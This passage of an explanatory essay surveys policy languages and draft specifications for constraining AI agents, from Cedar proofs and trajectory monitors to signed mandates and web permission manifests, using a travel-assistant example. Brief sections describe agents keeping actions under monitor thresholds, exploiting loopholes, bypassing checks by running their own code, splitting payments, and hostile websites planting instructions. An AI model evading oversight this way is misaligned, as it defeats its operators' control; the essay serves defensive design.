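entity Flight {
  cabin: String,
  price: Long,
  overnight: Bool
};
action bookFlight appliesTo {
  principal: Agent,
  resource: Flight,
  context: { customer: User, now: datetime }
};
```

"String" means text, "Long" means a whole number, and "Bool" means true or false. Prices are in cents. Cedar originally had no type for dates. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that adding one to Cedar's formal model took 26 working days, during which the developers had to resolve ambiguities in the proposal.

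Suppose Ana also wants to rule out overnight flights. Her rules then look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"bookFlight",
  resource
) when {
  context.customer == User::"ana" &&
  resource.cabin == "economy" &&
  resource.price <= 50000 &&
  context.now < datetime("2027-07-01")
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"bookFlight",
  resource
) when { resource.overnight };
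```

The round brackets hold the scope, which limits the rule to certain principals, actions and resources. The word "resource" on its own covers any flight. The curly brackets hold further tests, and "&&" means "and". Cedar allows a request that satisfies at least one permit rule and no forbid rule, and refuses all others.

| Test | €450 daytime flight | €380 overnight flight |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent and action | yes | yes |
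| Booking for Ana | yes | yes |
| Economy | yes | yes |
| At most 50,000 cents | yes | yes |
| Before 1 July 2027 | yes | yes |
| Satisfies the permit rule | yes | yes |
| Satisfies the forbid rule | no | yes |
| Decision | allow | refuse |

A daytime flight at €520 would also fail, because it satisfies no permit rule and Cedar denies by default.

When two exceptions conflict, a Catala program stops and reports the conflict, whereas Cedar resolves every conflict in favour of refusal without reporting it. If Ana later wants to allow one overnight flight to Tokyo, she has to write the exception into the forbid rule, because another permit rule won't override it. That is inconvenient, but it means nobody can cancel her ban by adding a permission elsewhere in the file.

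Even this short policy has a flaw. Cedar treats a date without a time zone as midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, which is 2 a.m. in Madrid in summer. If Ana lives in Madrid, her assistant can still book flights during the first two hours of July.

A misspelled field name can disable a ban in Cedar. Suppose a developer writes a rule that forbids an assistant from booking overnight flights, but misspells the field as "overnigth". Looking up a field that doesn't exist causes an error, and Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes one (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). The ban then has no effect, and the overnight booking goes through. The same mistake in a permit rule would only take away a permission.

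Cedar comes with a validator that catches the misspelling by checking each rule against the schema. Using the validator is optional, and its guarantee holds only for requests that match the schema. If some airlines don't report whether a flight is overnight, the developer can mark the field as optional, and the validator then requires the rule to check that the field exists before reading it. There are two ways to do this:

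```
when   { resource has overnight && resource.overnight }
unless { resource has overnight && !resource.overnight }
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The first line bans only flights recorded as overnight, so a flight with no information isn't banned. The second bans every flight except those recorded as daytime. Both versions pass the validator, and Ana's sentence could mean either.

### What the Cedar team proved and what it tested

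Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that Cedar refuses any request that satisfies a forbid rule or satisfies no permit rule. They also proved that the engine can safely skip rules that are irrelevant to a request, and that a rule the validator accepts will not cause a type error, such as comparing a price with a name, when the data fits the schema. Disselkoen and colleagues add proofs that the order of the rules never affects the result and that every evaluation finishes. Proofs about the validator account for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

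Applications use a separate engine written in the language Rust, which is more than nine times as long as the Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the Rust code correct directly but judged that the tools were not ready. Instead, they generate millions of random policies and requests every day and check that the two versions agree. They found four bugs while writing the proofs and 21 by testing. Six of those 21 came from tests of the parser, which has no Lean model. Developers who rely on Cedar's proofs therefore also rely on the engine matching the model, which the team has tested heavily but not proved.

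Cutler and colleagues also measured speed on three example applications. Cedar's typical decision was 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego's and 29 to 35 times as fast as that of OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships. These ratios probably overstate Cedar's advantage, because all three examples depend on nested groups, which Rego has no built-in way to follow, and OpenFGA's developers had not optimised the in-memory storage used in the test. The absolute differences are also tiny, with Cedar taking about 5 microseconds and Rego 676 on the largest version of one example. An AI agent usually spends far longer waiting for its language model, so speed is a weak reason to choose Cedar for agents.

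### Asking about every possible request

A better reason is that software can answer questions about the policy as a whole. Suppose the developer wants to let Ana fly premium economy and changes the cabin test from "is economy" to "is not business". Tests on economy, premium economy and business flights give the right answers, but the new rule also permits first class. An analyser doesn't need sample flights, because it treats the cabin, the price and every other fact about the request as unknowns.

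Write O(r) for "the old rules allow request r" and N(r) for the same statement about the new rules. Both are logical formulas that follow directly from the text of the policies. The edit allows something new if and only if some request makes this formula true:

N(r) and not O(r)

Only the cabin test has changed, so the formula is true exactly when the cabin is neither business nor economy and the request passes all the other tests. The analyser gives the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The solver could return a first-class flight for €500 or a flight whose cabin field is blank, both of which the developer would probably want to exclude. If the solver had proved that no such values exist, the developer would know that the edit permits no new requests that fit the schema.

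Asking the question in both directions shows whether the new rules are equivalent to the old ones, more permissive, less permissive, or more permissive in some respects and less in others. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application in which users can view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits this rule into three shorter ones: owners can view their photos, anyone can view image files, and nobody can view private files. The new version is easier to read and looks equivalent, but the analyser reports that it is less permissive because the third rule stops owners from viewing their own private photos.

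The result of an analysis also depends on the schema. Cutler and colleagues describe a change to a code-hosting site's rules that is harmless at first but becomes too permissive if somebody later adds an action to the schema's "write" group. This happens because the new wording covers every action in the group, while the old wording covers only the actions it names. A company that had proved the change safe would have to run the analysis again after editing the schema.

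Analysers can have bugs too, so their developers try to prove that they are sound and complete. An analyser is sound if a property holds whenever the analyser reports that it does, and complete if every violation it reports can occur. Zelkova, a tool that AWS runs about a billion times a day on an older policy language, is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms. Cutler and colleagues proved by hand that Cedar's translation into logic is sound and complete. Torlak has since used a computer to check proofs of soundness and completeness for five whole analyses, including the one that determines whether an edit allows anything new. These proofs assume that the solver is correct, and that the data contains no references to missing items and no group that is a member of itself.

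Writing and proving the five analyses took one working day, after more than 600 hours of work on the underlying framework. For eight example applications published by Cedar's developers, typical queries took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. In three of the eight, the tool found rules that were redundant or had no effect because of another rule. Experts in the language wrote these applications as showcase examples, so ordinary policies probably contain more such mistakes.

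### What the language leaves out

These questions can be answered for Cedar policies because the language does not allow general loops or unrestricted searches through the data. Policies can add and compare numbers, but in the version Cutler and colleagues describe, they can multiply a number only by a constant.

Statements about "every" item are a particular problem for the solver. Cedar lets one team belong to another, but membership must never be circular. Without this rule, the solver may report a violation that depends on team A belonging to team B and B to A. The rule can be written as a statement that no possible team ever belongs to itself, but using "for all" in this way makes the question undecidable. No method is then guaranteed to answer it, and in practice the solver may run out of time. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a given policy can access only a limited number of items,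 so they state the condition separately for each of those instead of using "for all".

Ana may notice the restrictions if she meant €500 as a limit on all her travel. Cedar cannot go through a list of past tickets and add up the prices. The application has to keep the total and supply it with each request, so that the rule can say:

```
context.spent + resource.price <= 50000
```

This would stop the assistant from splitting a €900 journey into two tickets at €450, if the total is correct. The analyser treats "spent" as a number that could have any value and doesn't check how the application calculates it. A mistake such as failing to count cancelled tickets would be in the application's code, which Cedar's proofs don't cover. In Rego, the policy writer could put the addition in the policy itself, where an auditor could at least read it, but would lose the ability to compare any two policies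 automatically.

### Rules about sequences of actions

A running total is a simple summary of past events, but AI agents often need rules that depend on the past in other ways. Ana might let her assistant read private files and send emails, but not let it send data to outsiders after it has read a private file. Each action is acceptable on its own, so a rule based only on the current request cannot express this restriction.

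Schneider worked out the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). One example in the paper, that a program must not send messages after reading a file, is almost the same as Ana's rule. Schneider describes it with a security automaton, a machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them as the program acts.

| State | Program reads a file | Program tries to send | Anything else |
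|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | switch to "file read" | allow | allow |
| File read | allow | stop the program | allow |

The monitor that runs this automaton has to store only whether the program has read a file, which takes one bit of memory however long the program runs.

Schneider also proved that monitors that work by watching a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that some bad thing never happens, where any violation becomes definite at a particular moment. "The assistant must eventually send Ana her receipt" is not a safety property, because the receipt could still arrive however long she has waited. Adding "within an hour" makes a violation definite, but the monitor still can't enforce the rule, because the hour will run out even if it stops the assistant. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, studied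 monitors that can also insert actions of their own, and so could in principle send the receipt themselves.

Ultimately, Ana wants outsiders to learn nothing from her private files, and this is not a safety property either. A message reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, but a monitor observes only what actually happened. For example, an assistant that reads Ana's medical letters and then books a hotel beside a cancer clinic has revealed something without quoting the letters. A monitor can enforce the stricter rule "no sending after reading", but that rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a question to the hotel about parking. Schneider warns that it works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending. For an AI agent, these would include web searches, calendar invitations and bookings.

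### Policies over an agent's whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, apply the same idea to companies with many agents. They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including facts such as its registered purpose. Pᵢ is its path so far, a list of i completed steps, each with a type, an input and an output. The symbol s\* stands for the next action, which the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. Σ (sigma) is a record that all the company's agents share. It might list which agents have seen which kinds of data, for example. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

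Ordinary access control is the special case in which the function depends only on the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 if the type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. Cedar's rules can also use other information, such as the price and the time, but they can account for earlier steps only if the application supplies that information. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a policy in this sense, because nothing evaluates the action against it.

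One of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues work out is a graduated version of Ana's rule. Each source of data has a sensitivity level. If the proposed action sends data outside the company, the score is the highest level the agent has read so far in the task, divided by the maximum of the scale. For any other action, the score is 0. Here is how it would treat Ana's assistant on a scale from 0 to 4:

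| Proposed step | Highest level read so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public timetable (level 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a hotel about parking | 0 | 0 |
| Read Ana's calendar (level 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Send the hotel her dates | 2 | 0.5 |
| Read her passport scan (level 4) | 2 | 0 |
| Thank the hotel for its reply | 4 | 1 |

The company decides which scores let the action through, which call for a person's approval and which block it.

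A path can run to thousands of steps, but this policy needs to store only one number per task, the highest sensitivity level so far, and update it after each step. Kaptein and colleagues expect that most practical policies can work from a few such values, such as whether somebody has approved the task and how many steps it has taken. Storing so little makes the rule cruder. The number doesn't record whether the passport details are in the message, so the thank-you note gets the maximum score. The number also covers only one task, so an agent with a long-term memory might read the passport in one task, save the details in a note, and send them in the next, unless the note carries the passport's sensitivity level. Companies that want to audit decisions later have to keep the full path anyway, and that log contains the data the policy protects.

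A developer can combine this approach with Cedar by passing the stored value in the context:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendOutside", resource)
when { context.highestLevelRead >= 3 };
```

Software can then analyse the rule like any other, but the Cedar analyser can't check whether the application updates the level after each file.

The probabilities need more caution than the stored values. When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores as follows:

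v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The combined score is the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent, and two policies that react to the same email usually aren't. Ten policies that each give an action a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy considers serious. Kaptein and Khan describe one implementation, from Kyvvu, a company with which they are affiliated. Its scores express how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. The work is conceptual and includes no experiments.

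It also assumes that agents do not plan around the rules. Kaptein and colleagues consider this reasonable for current agents but fragile, since an agent that could see its own scores might learn to keep each step below the threshold. The assumption looks optimistic, because the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested readily exploited loopholes in their tasks. An agent that can run its own code might avoid the check, for example by writing a program that sends the email directly. No policy can prevent an action that bypasses the monitor, so the company has to restrict what the agent's code can reach.

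### Intentions and facts outside the proof

De Vos and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a system's design against its policy, from validation, which checks whether the policy represents what the people concerned need. Cedar's analyser can prove that two versions of Ana's rules are equivalent even if both contain the €5,000 limit that she typed by mistake. A policy written by a language model can be wrong in the same way. In *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer approves the meaning of each requirement before the software checks anything against it.

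Schneider recommends deriving consequences from a formal rule and checking whether any conflict with the informal one. An analyser can help by producing examples that the rule's author would not have thought of, such as the first-class ticket for €500. Somebody who knows what Ana wants still has to judge whether that ticket is a mistake or a bargain she would be happy to accept.

The facts in a request come from outside as well. An airline might advertise a fare of €480 and add €60 for a cabin bag at the last step. If the application passes on the advertised fare, the request satisfies Ana's rule and Cedar correctly allows it, although she ends up paying €540. The developer could require the total including fees, but the schema can only specify that the price is a whole number and can't ensure that the airline has included the bag.

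## What published specifications for AI agents and companies define

Even a flawless rule about Ana's flights depends on facts the rule doesn't contain, such as which company is selling the ticket and whether the assistant acts for her. Several published formats aim to supply such facts in a form that programs can check. Some identify companies or describe agents, while others carry a customer's permission to a seller or set out how visiting agents should behave on a website. The format for identifying companies is an established international standard, but most of the agent formats are proposals by one person or a small group.

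Many of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires within six months unless its author replaces it, and it carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". A field marked "required" in an individual draft is binding only on those who choose to follow the draft.

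### Who a company is

When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which of its many subsidiaries owed what to whom. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) was created in response to that crisis. Under the standard ISO 17442, each registered organisation has a code of 20 letters and digits. The last two are check digits, which let a program catch most typing mistakes without looking anything up. The program replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11, and so on), reads the result as one long number and checks that dividing it by 97 leaves a remainder of 1.

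The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the system, has the code 506700GE1G29325QX363. Replacing each letter with a two-digit number (A is 10, B is 11, and so on) gives 5067001614116293252633363, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. If someone types 29235 instead of 29325, the remainder is 48 and the program rejects the code.

Valid check digits don't prove that a company exists, because anyone can calculate them for an invented one. A program therefore has to look the code up in the foundation's public database. The record contains the company's official name, its addresses, its entry in the local business register and, in many cases, the parent companies that include it in their accounts. An accredited issuer checks these details against official sources. The company is supposed to renew the record every year, but some companies let it lapse.

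A fraudster can also copy a real company's code from the public database. The signed version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), addresses this with a chain of credentials. The foundation signs a credential for an approved issuer, the issuer signs one for the company, and further credentials can name people in specific roles there, such as the chief financial officer. A program that trusts the foundation's key can check the whole chain, so a copied code is useless without the company's private key.

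For Ana, this would stop a reseller from posing as a particular airline. The reseller could still call itself an airline under its own name, because an LEI record doesn't classify companies by industry. To avoid sending her passport number to a reseller with a valid LEI, her assistant would still need the aviation authority's credential.

### How agents describe themselves

Nederveld (2026), in *Agent Definition Language (ADL)*, proposes a file that serves as a "passport" for an AI agent. Another agent, a gateway or a person should be able to decide from the file alone whether to deal with the agent. This is a complete one:

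```
{
  "adl_spec": "0.2.0",
  "name": "Ana's travel assistant",
  "description": "Finds and books flights.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "data_classification": { "sensitivity": "public" }
}
```

Only the five fields here are compulsory. The agent's maker, unique identifier, permissions and any signature are optional, so a valid file can leave out most of what someone would look for when checking who the agent is and what it may do.

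To make the file easier to trust, Nederveld recommends using a web address on the provider's own domain as the agent's identifier, since an outsider can't normally publish a file there. Developers can also include an attestation from the provider or a third party. Software must treat unsigned files from unknown sources as potentially malicious. But a valid signature proves little if the key for checking it comes from the same file, because someone who changes the permissions can insert a new key and sign the file again. Software reading the file needs to get the key from a source the forger doesn't control.

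The only required statement about risk, the sensitivity of the agent's data, has a similar weakness. A validator can check that the agent's overall label is at least as high as the label for each of its tools. But if the developer labels everything "public", the file passes, even though this assistant holds a passport number.

Nederveld's permissions cover websites, files, commands and computing resources. The core format has no field for Ana's €500 limit. The software that runs the agent must refuse whatever the file does not grant, and a prohibition overrides a permission. If that software can't enforce some part of the file, it must warn the user. An airline that reads the file gets no such warning and can't tell whether anything enforces the permissions. Publishing the permissions can also help attackers, because a list of the servers an agent may contact can show how a company's internal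 network is organised. Nederveld advises developers to remove such details from public versions. This version of the draft expired on 19 September 2026.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) starts from the rules of the organisation that deploys an agent. A policy card lists what the agent may do in a particular job, what it must record, how long to keep the records, and who reviews them. Each rule specifies a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation (passing the decision to a person).

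The main example is a bank's payment agent. Its card allows payments of up to £2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.7, the device is trustworthy and the payee is not under sanctions. It requires escalation for several warning signs, including a location mismatch or a payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee. It denies payments outright if, for instance, the identity check failed. Here is how the three published rules treat three payments that raise no other concerns:

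| Payment | "Allow" rule applies | "Escalate" rule applies | "Deny" rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 to a known payee | yes | no | no |
| £300 to a known payee, location mismatch | yes | yes | no |
| £300 to a new payee | no | no | no |

Only the first payment has a clear result. The second depends on whether "escalate" overrides "allow", and the third on what happens when no rule applies. Mavračić presents these rules as a selection, so the full card may settle both payments, but a program still needs a defined way to handle conflicting rules and cases that no rule covers. Cedar and XACML define this in the language itself. Mavračić leaves the formal semantics to future work and suggests translating cards into such a language. A translation into Cedar would also need a way to represent escalation, because Cedar's engine can only allow or refuse a request.

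The software that checks policy cards requires each card to refer to the EU's AI Act, a NIST framework and an international management standard. A company can pass this check by inserting a code such as "EUAA-Art72", which stands for an article of the AI Act, whether or not the company does what the article requires. The references may help an honest company's auditor find the relevant evidence, but they don't replace the audit. Mavračić's company has published the format for anyone to use, but no standards body has adopted it.

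### Ana's permission as a signed mandate

A policy card tells an agent's own operator what the agent may do. A seller needs to know whether the customer authorised the purchase. Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, proposes a signed file for this purpose, with one block for the permitted actions, one for the limits and one for the period of validity. In shortened form, Ana's permission might look like this:

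```
{
  "issuer": "did:example:ana",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:assistant",
    "aae": {
      "mandate": {
        "actions": ["read", "book", "pay", "delegate"],
        "purpose": "Flights for Ana",
        "delegation_policy": { "max_depth": 2 }
      },
      "constraints": {
        "max_transaction_value":
          { "value": 500, "currency": "EUR", "required": true },
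        "cabin": { "value": "economy", "required": true }
      },
      "validity": {
        "not_before": "2027-05-01T00:00:00Z",
        "not_after": "2027-06-30T21:59:59Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The strings that begin with "did" are decentralised identifiers, names that a program can look up to find the holder's public keys. The expiry time is one second before midnight in Madrid, which avoids the two extra hours that Ana's Cedar policy allowed in July.

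An airline that receives the mandate checks Ana's signature, the dates, the action and each limit. It must also confirm that the sender is the assistant and not a thief who has copied the file, so it sends a random number for the assistant to sign with its private key. The airline accepts each number only once.

Kroehl defines the price cap but not the cabin rule, which is an addition for Ana's case. Anybody may add such limits. An airline whose software doesn't recognise one has to reject the mandate, unless the issuer has marked the limit as optional. So an airline can't quietly ignore Ana's cabin rule, though it could recognise the rule and count premium economy as economy. Writing "economy only" in the "purpose" field would have no effect, because that text is only for people who read the logs.

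The cap applies to each payment, so the assistant could still split the €900 journey into smaller payments, as it could under a plain Cedar rule. Ana could mark the mandate as single-use, but each airline keeps its own record of the mandates it has accepted, so the assistant could use it once with each of ten airlines. Someone could define a new limit on total spending, but each airline knows only what the assistant has spent with it.

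Kroehl leaves a running total out of the strictest part of the format, an optional set of detailed rules called grants, so that an auditor can repeat a decision years later without a reliable history of earlier purchases. Any two programs that apply the same grants to the same transaction must reach the same verdict and produce an identical record of how they reached it. Kroehl acknowledges that a limit set in a grant therefore "bounds each transfer, never their sum".

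Cancelling the mandate is also difficult. The format has a field for a web address where an airline can check whether the customer has withdrawn permission. But a stranger could supply an address that makes the airline's servers contact systems they shouldn't, and the draft does not yet define a safe way to make the request. For now, airlines are to refuse any mandate that includes such an address. If Ana leaves it out so that her assistant can book flights, she has no dependable way to tell every airline that she has changed her mind. Kroehl recommends that mandates for valuable transactions last minutes or hours, but Ana's lasts two months.

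### Authority that only shrinks

Ana's assistant may hand the booking to a specialist agent, which may use another agent to pay. Under Kroehl's rules, as under Racioppi's, each agent can pass on only permissions it has. The permitted actions must be a subset of the parent agent's, the price cap can't be higher, and the period of validity must fall within the parent's. Each handover also adds one to a depth counter, which may not exceed the maximum Ana set.

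| Handover | Actions | Cap per payment | Expires | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her assistant | read, book, pay, delegate | €500 | 30 June | 0 of 2 |
| Assistant to booking agent | read, book, pay, delegate | €400 | 15 June | 1 of 2 |
| Booking agent to payment agent | pay | €380 | 10 June | 2 of 2 |

The airline checks every link in the chain. Ana allowed €500, but the booking agent's own cap is €400, so the chain would fail if that agent gave the payment agent a cap of €450. The chain would also fail if the booking agent left out the cap. A cap of 380 US dollars would fail too, because the airline compares only amounts in the same currency. The payment agent can't pass its authority on, because that would bring the depth to 3. If the airline can't tell whether a new limit is tighter than the old one, it must reject the chain.

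The method gives Ana a useful guarantee even if she doesn't know which agents will take part. It doesn't ensure that the agents are competent or that the assistant chose them well, so a payment agent with a valid mandate for €380 could still pay for the wrong flight.

The evidence that programmers can implement all this is uneven. Kroehl has published 26 test cases for the grants and the records of verdicts, with exact expected results, and a second, separately written program reproduced every result. The tests don't cover delegation chains, cancellation or the exchange that proves the assistant's identity, so two programs could pass every test and still disagree about a chain like Ana's. Kroehl says the format derives from a system in operation since March 2026. The draft is an independent submission, and this version expires on 10 March 2027.

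### The same permission through OAuth

Kroehl's design lets an airline evaluate the customer's file itself. OAuth, the protocol behind the screens where users allow an app to read their calendar, relies on an intermediary called an authorization server. The server issues the app a token, which the calendar service checks with each request. Ordinary tokens list broad permissions such as "read calendar". In *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, Cruz (2026) proposes adding to these tokens the agent's identity, its task, the permitted actions and their limits, the steps that need a person's approval, and the history of any delegation.

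Cruz defines a small formal grammar for the names of actions:

```
action-name = component *( "." component )
component   = ALPHA *( ALPHA / DIGIT / "-" / "_" )
```

The asterisk means "any number of", including none, and the slash means "or". "flights.book" is a valid name and "flights..book" isn't. Services must compare names exactly, so "flights.Book" is a different action from "flights.book". The grammar can't specify whether "flights.book" includes reserving a seat without paying. Services have to agree on that elsewhere, and Kroehl likewise leaves the meaning of most actions to vocabularies that each industry would publish.

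Cruz defines many limits in detail. For example, an hourly quota restarts on the hour, and failed requests count towards it. But none of the standard limits is a price cap, so Ana's €500 limit would need an extension. The rules for combining permissions are also ambiguous. Suppose a token allows "flights.book" on one airline's website and, in a separate entry, on another's. Cruz writes that a request succeeds if any entry allows it, but also that the service should use the first entry that matches. A booking on the second website would succeed under the first rule but might fail under the second.

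When an agent delegates, the authorization server must issue a weaker token, for instance one with fewer permitted actions or an earlier expiry, and can't add new actions. But services count requests separately for each token. An assistant limited to 50 searches an hour could obtain tokens for ten sub-agents, each limited to 40. Every sub-agent has less authority than the assistant, but together they can make 400 searches an hour. Limiting the whole team would require a shared count.

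The token can also carry a requirement that a person approve a payment, but the service has to arrange the approval by other means. This version of the draft expired on 6 August 2026.

Competing drafts cause trouble even where they use nearly the same words. All three drafts let somebody list the internet domains an agent may contact. Suppose the list contains only "airline.example" and the agent wants to reach "pay.airline.example":

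| Draft | Does the list cover the payment page? |
|---|---|
| Nederveld | no, an entry without a wildcard matches only itself |
| Cruz | yes, an entry covers its subdomains |
| Kroehl | the definition of the list doesn't settle it |

A program that copied the list exactly from one format to another could therefore change the agent's permissions, and the file would still pass the syntax check in both formats.

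### Websites that address agents

The airline may have wishes of its own about how agents use its site. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, modelled on robots.txt. It governs what an agent may do on a page, such as click a button or submit a form. An airline's file might include this:

```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "#fares", "allowed": true },
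  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#pay", "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Hold seats without intending to buy them." }
]
```

The "selector" identifies part of a page using the notation web designers use for styling, so "#pay" means the element with the label "pay". An agent may read the fares, but it may submit the payment form only after a person confirms. Ana's mandate doesn't require her confirmation, but a compliant assistant would still ask for it because it must follow both her limits and the site's.

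Marro and colleagues wrote a library that reads the file and checks each click or form before the agent's browser carries it out, so a forbidden click never reaches the page. The library enforces the rules on the agent's side, where the agent's operator can switch it off. The airline also can't see whether a person confirmed the payment. The check doesn't help if a redesign changes the label from "pay" to "checkout" and nobody updates the file. Marro and colleagues offer a second tool that can generate the file from the site's current pages.

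The rule about holding seats concerns intent, which a browser can't check. The library passes it to the language model as text, and the model might not follow it. Free text also lets a hostile website send instructions to the agent, for example to reveal the customer's budget. Marro and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat the whole file as untrusted input.

The group proposing the format expects it to suit shops, booking services and public offices, which benefit when agents complete tasks, more than sites that depend on advertising. The design deliberately omits enforcement so that a small website needs only a text file. The group has published working software, but the format is a proposal, and its usefulness depends on whether the makers of popular agents adopt it.

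### Verified identity or evidence for each action

The formats reflect a disagreement about what a machine should be able to learn about an agent. Many governments and companies want to start with a verified identity. NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It considers this especially important in finance and health care, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction later. Singapore's government framework for AI agents, which Kroehl quotes, recommends that each agent have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), official Doug Cossa said US agencies do not yet have a unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

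Liability is the most persuasive reason. If an assistant exceeds Ana's budget, somebody has to find out which agents took part, what authority they had and who should pay. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions also point out that existing bot detectors mostly try to block automation and can't recognise an agent that a customer has properly authorised. The coalitions want standards that cryptographically bind an agent to the person who authorised it.

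It is less clear what the identifier should identify. At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026, two working groups discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes that discussion and adds the case of an agent that creates a sub-agent for part of a task. If ten thousand people use the same travel assistant, an identifier for the software doesn't show which of them made a booking. An identifier for each user's copy would, which would also make that user easier to track.

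In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST invited comments on questions as basic as how AI agents differ from other software agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST published a set of design principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). The post is guidance for designers and doesn't oblige anyone to build a particular system.

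The opposing view, as Flanagan puts it, is that knowing which software makes a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. A well-known agent can misunderstand its instructions, or a malicious web page can plant new ones, while the agent's identifier and signature remain valid. On this view, a service should ask for evidence whenever an agent attempts something consequential, such as a purchase: a mandate that covers that purchase, proof that the agent holding the mandate is the one it names, and a record that others can check afterwards. Flanagan notes that a service can often establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

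Evidence about the action seems more useful than proof of identity for deciding whether to accept a booking. A mandate with a €500 cap lets the airline reject a €520 ticket, which even the most thorough identity check does not. But like an identity check, a mandate doesn't reveal intent, so an agent can use a valid one to buy a ticket for the wrong week. Kroehl's mandate also needs identifiers, because otherwise a thief could present a copy. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an identifier must be traceable to a named person, and who should be able to trace it. An airline needs the passenger's name anyway, but a price-comparison site doesn't.

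Flanagan's main worry is privacy. A person might ask an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request reveals much more than an ordinary visit to an airline's website. If many services see the same identifier, they can combine their information, even if none of them had a name to begin with.

Asking for evidence at every step can make this worse. Under Kroehl's grants, each verdict comes with an unencrypted record, so anyone who holds it can see the values tested and the limits. A shorter record would reveal less, but an auditor could no longer repeat the decision. The airline can also see from the mandate itself that Ana will pay up to €500. A human travel agent who wanted a good price wouldn't reveal that. Kroehl hopes later versions can prove that a price was within a limit without disclosing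 either number, but the current draft doesn't define how.

All of this concerns agents that identify themselves. An agent can also use an ordinary web browser and pose as a human customer, or submit a false description. Marro and colleagues accept that some agents will break the rules and argue that websites could then concentrate on blocking those agents instead of all agents. Websites would still have to detect the rule-breakers. NIST's project doesn't address that problem for now. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, it excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may include them.

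A service can avoid the need to detect undeclared agents by requiring the same evidence from everybody. An airline could let anyone look at fares but require a signed authorisation for each payment, whether a person or a program fills in the form. An agent posing as Ana could then see the fares but could not pay without her authorisation. The drawback is that Ana would also have to provide one when she books the flight herself.

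## Experiments in turning legal text into code

If airlines required a signed mandate from every customer, each airline and the maker of Ana's assistant would have to write software to apply it. The signature would be little help if the airline's program and the assistant's interpreted "economy, up to €500" differently. Researchers have tested how often such differences arise by giving one rule to several encoders and comparing the results of their programs. The results often differ, even when the rule looks simple. Some of these experiments compare the programs only with one another, so they can't establish which program is right. Others use an answer key or official records, which also have weaknesses.

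### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether a speed limit is as easy to encode as it looks. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) lists the paper among those presented at Stanford that April. The researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers, working separately, write programs to count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

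In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, the speed limit is 50 miles per hour and the sensor records 49, 51, 52, 50, 53, 56, 54 and 49.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 5 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 | 2 |
| Each such run that goes above 55 | 1 |
| Each such run that goes above 60 | 0 |

The first two programs apply the limit strictly, but a limit of 50 doesn't define where one offence ends and the next begins. Lawmakers had little reason to define this when police officers took single readings with a speed gun. The other two programs copy the officers' habit of overlooking the first five or ten miles per hour over the limit. That habit has some justification, because the test car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

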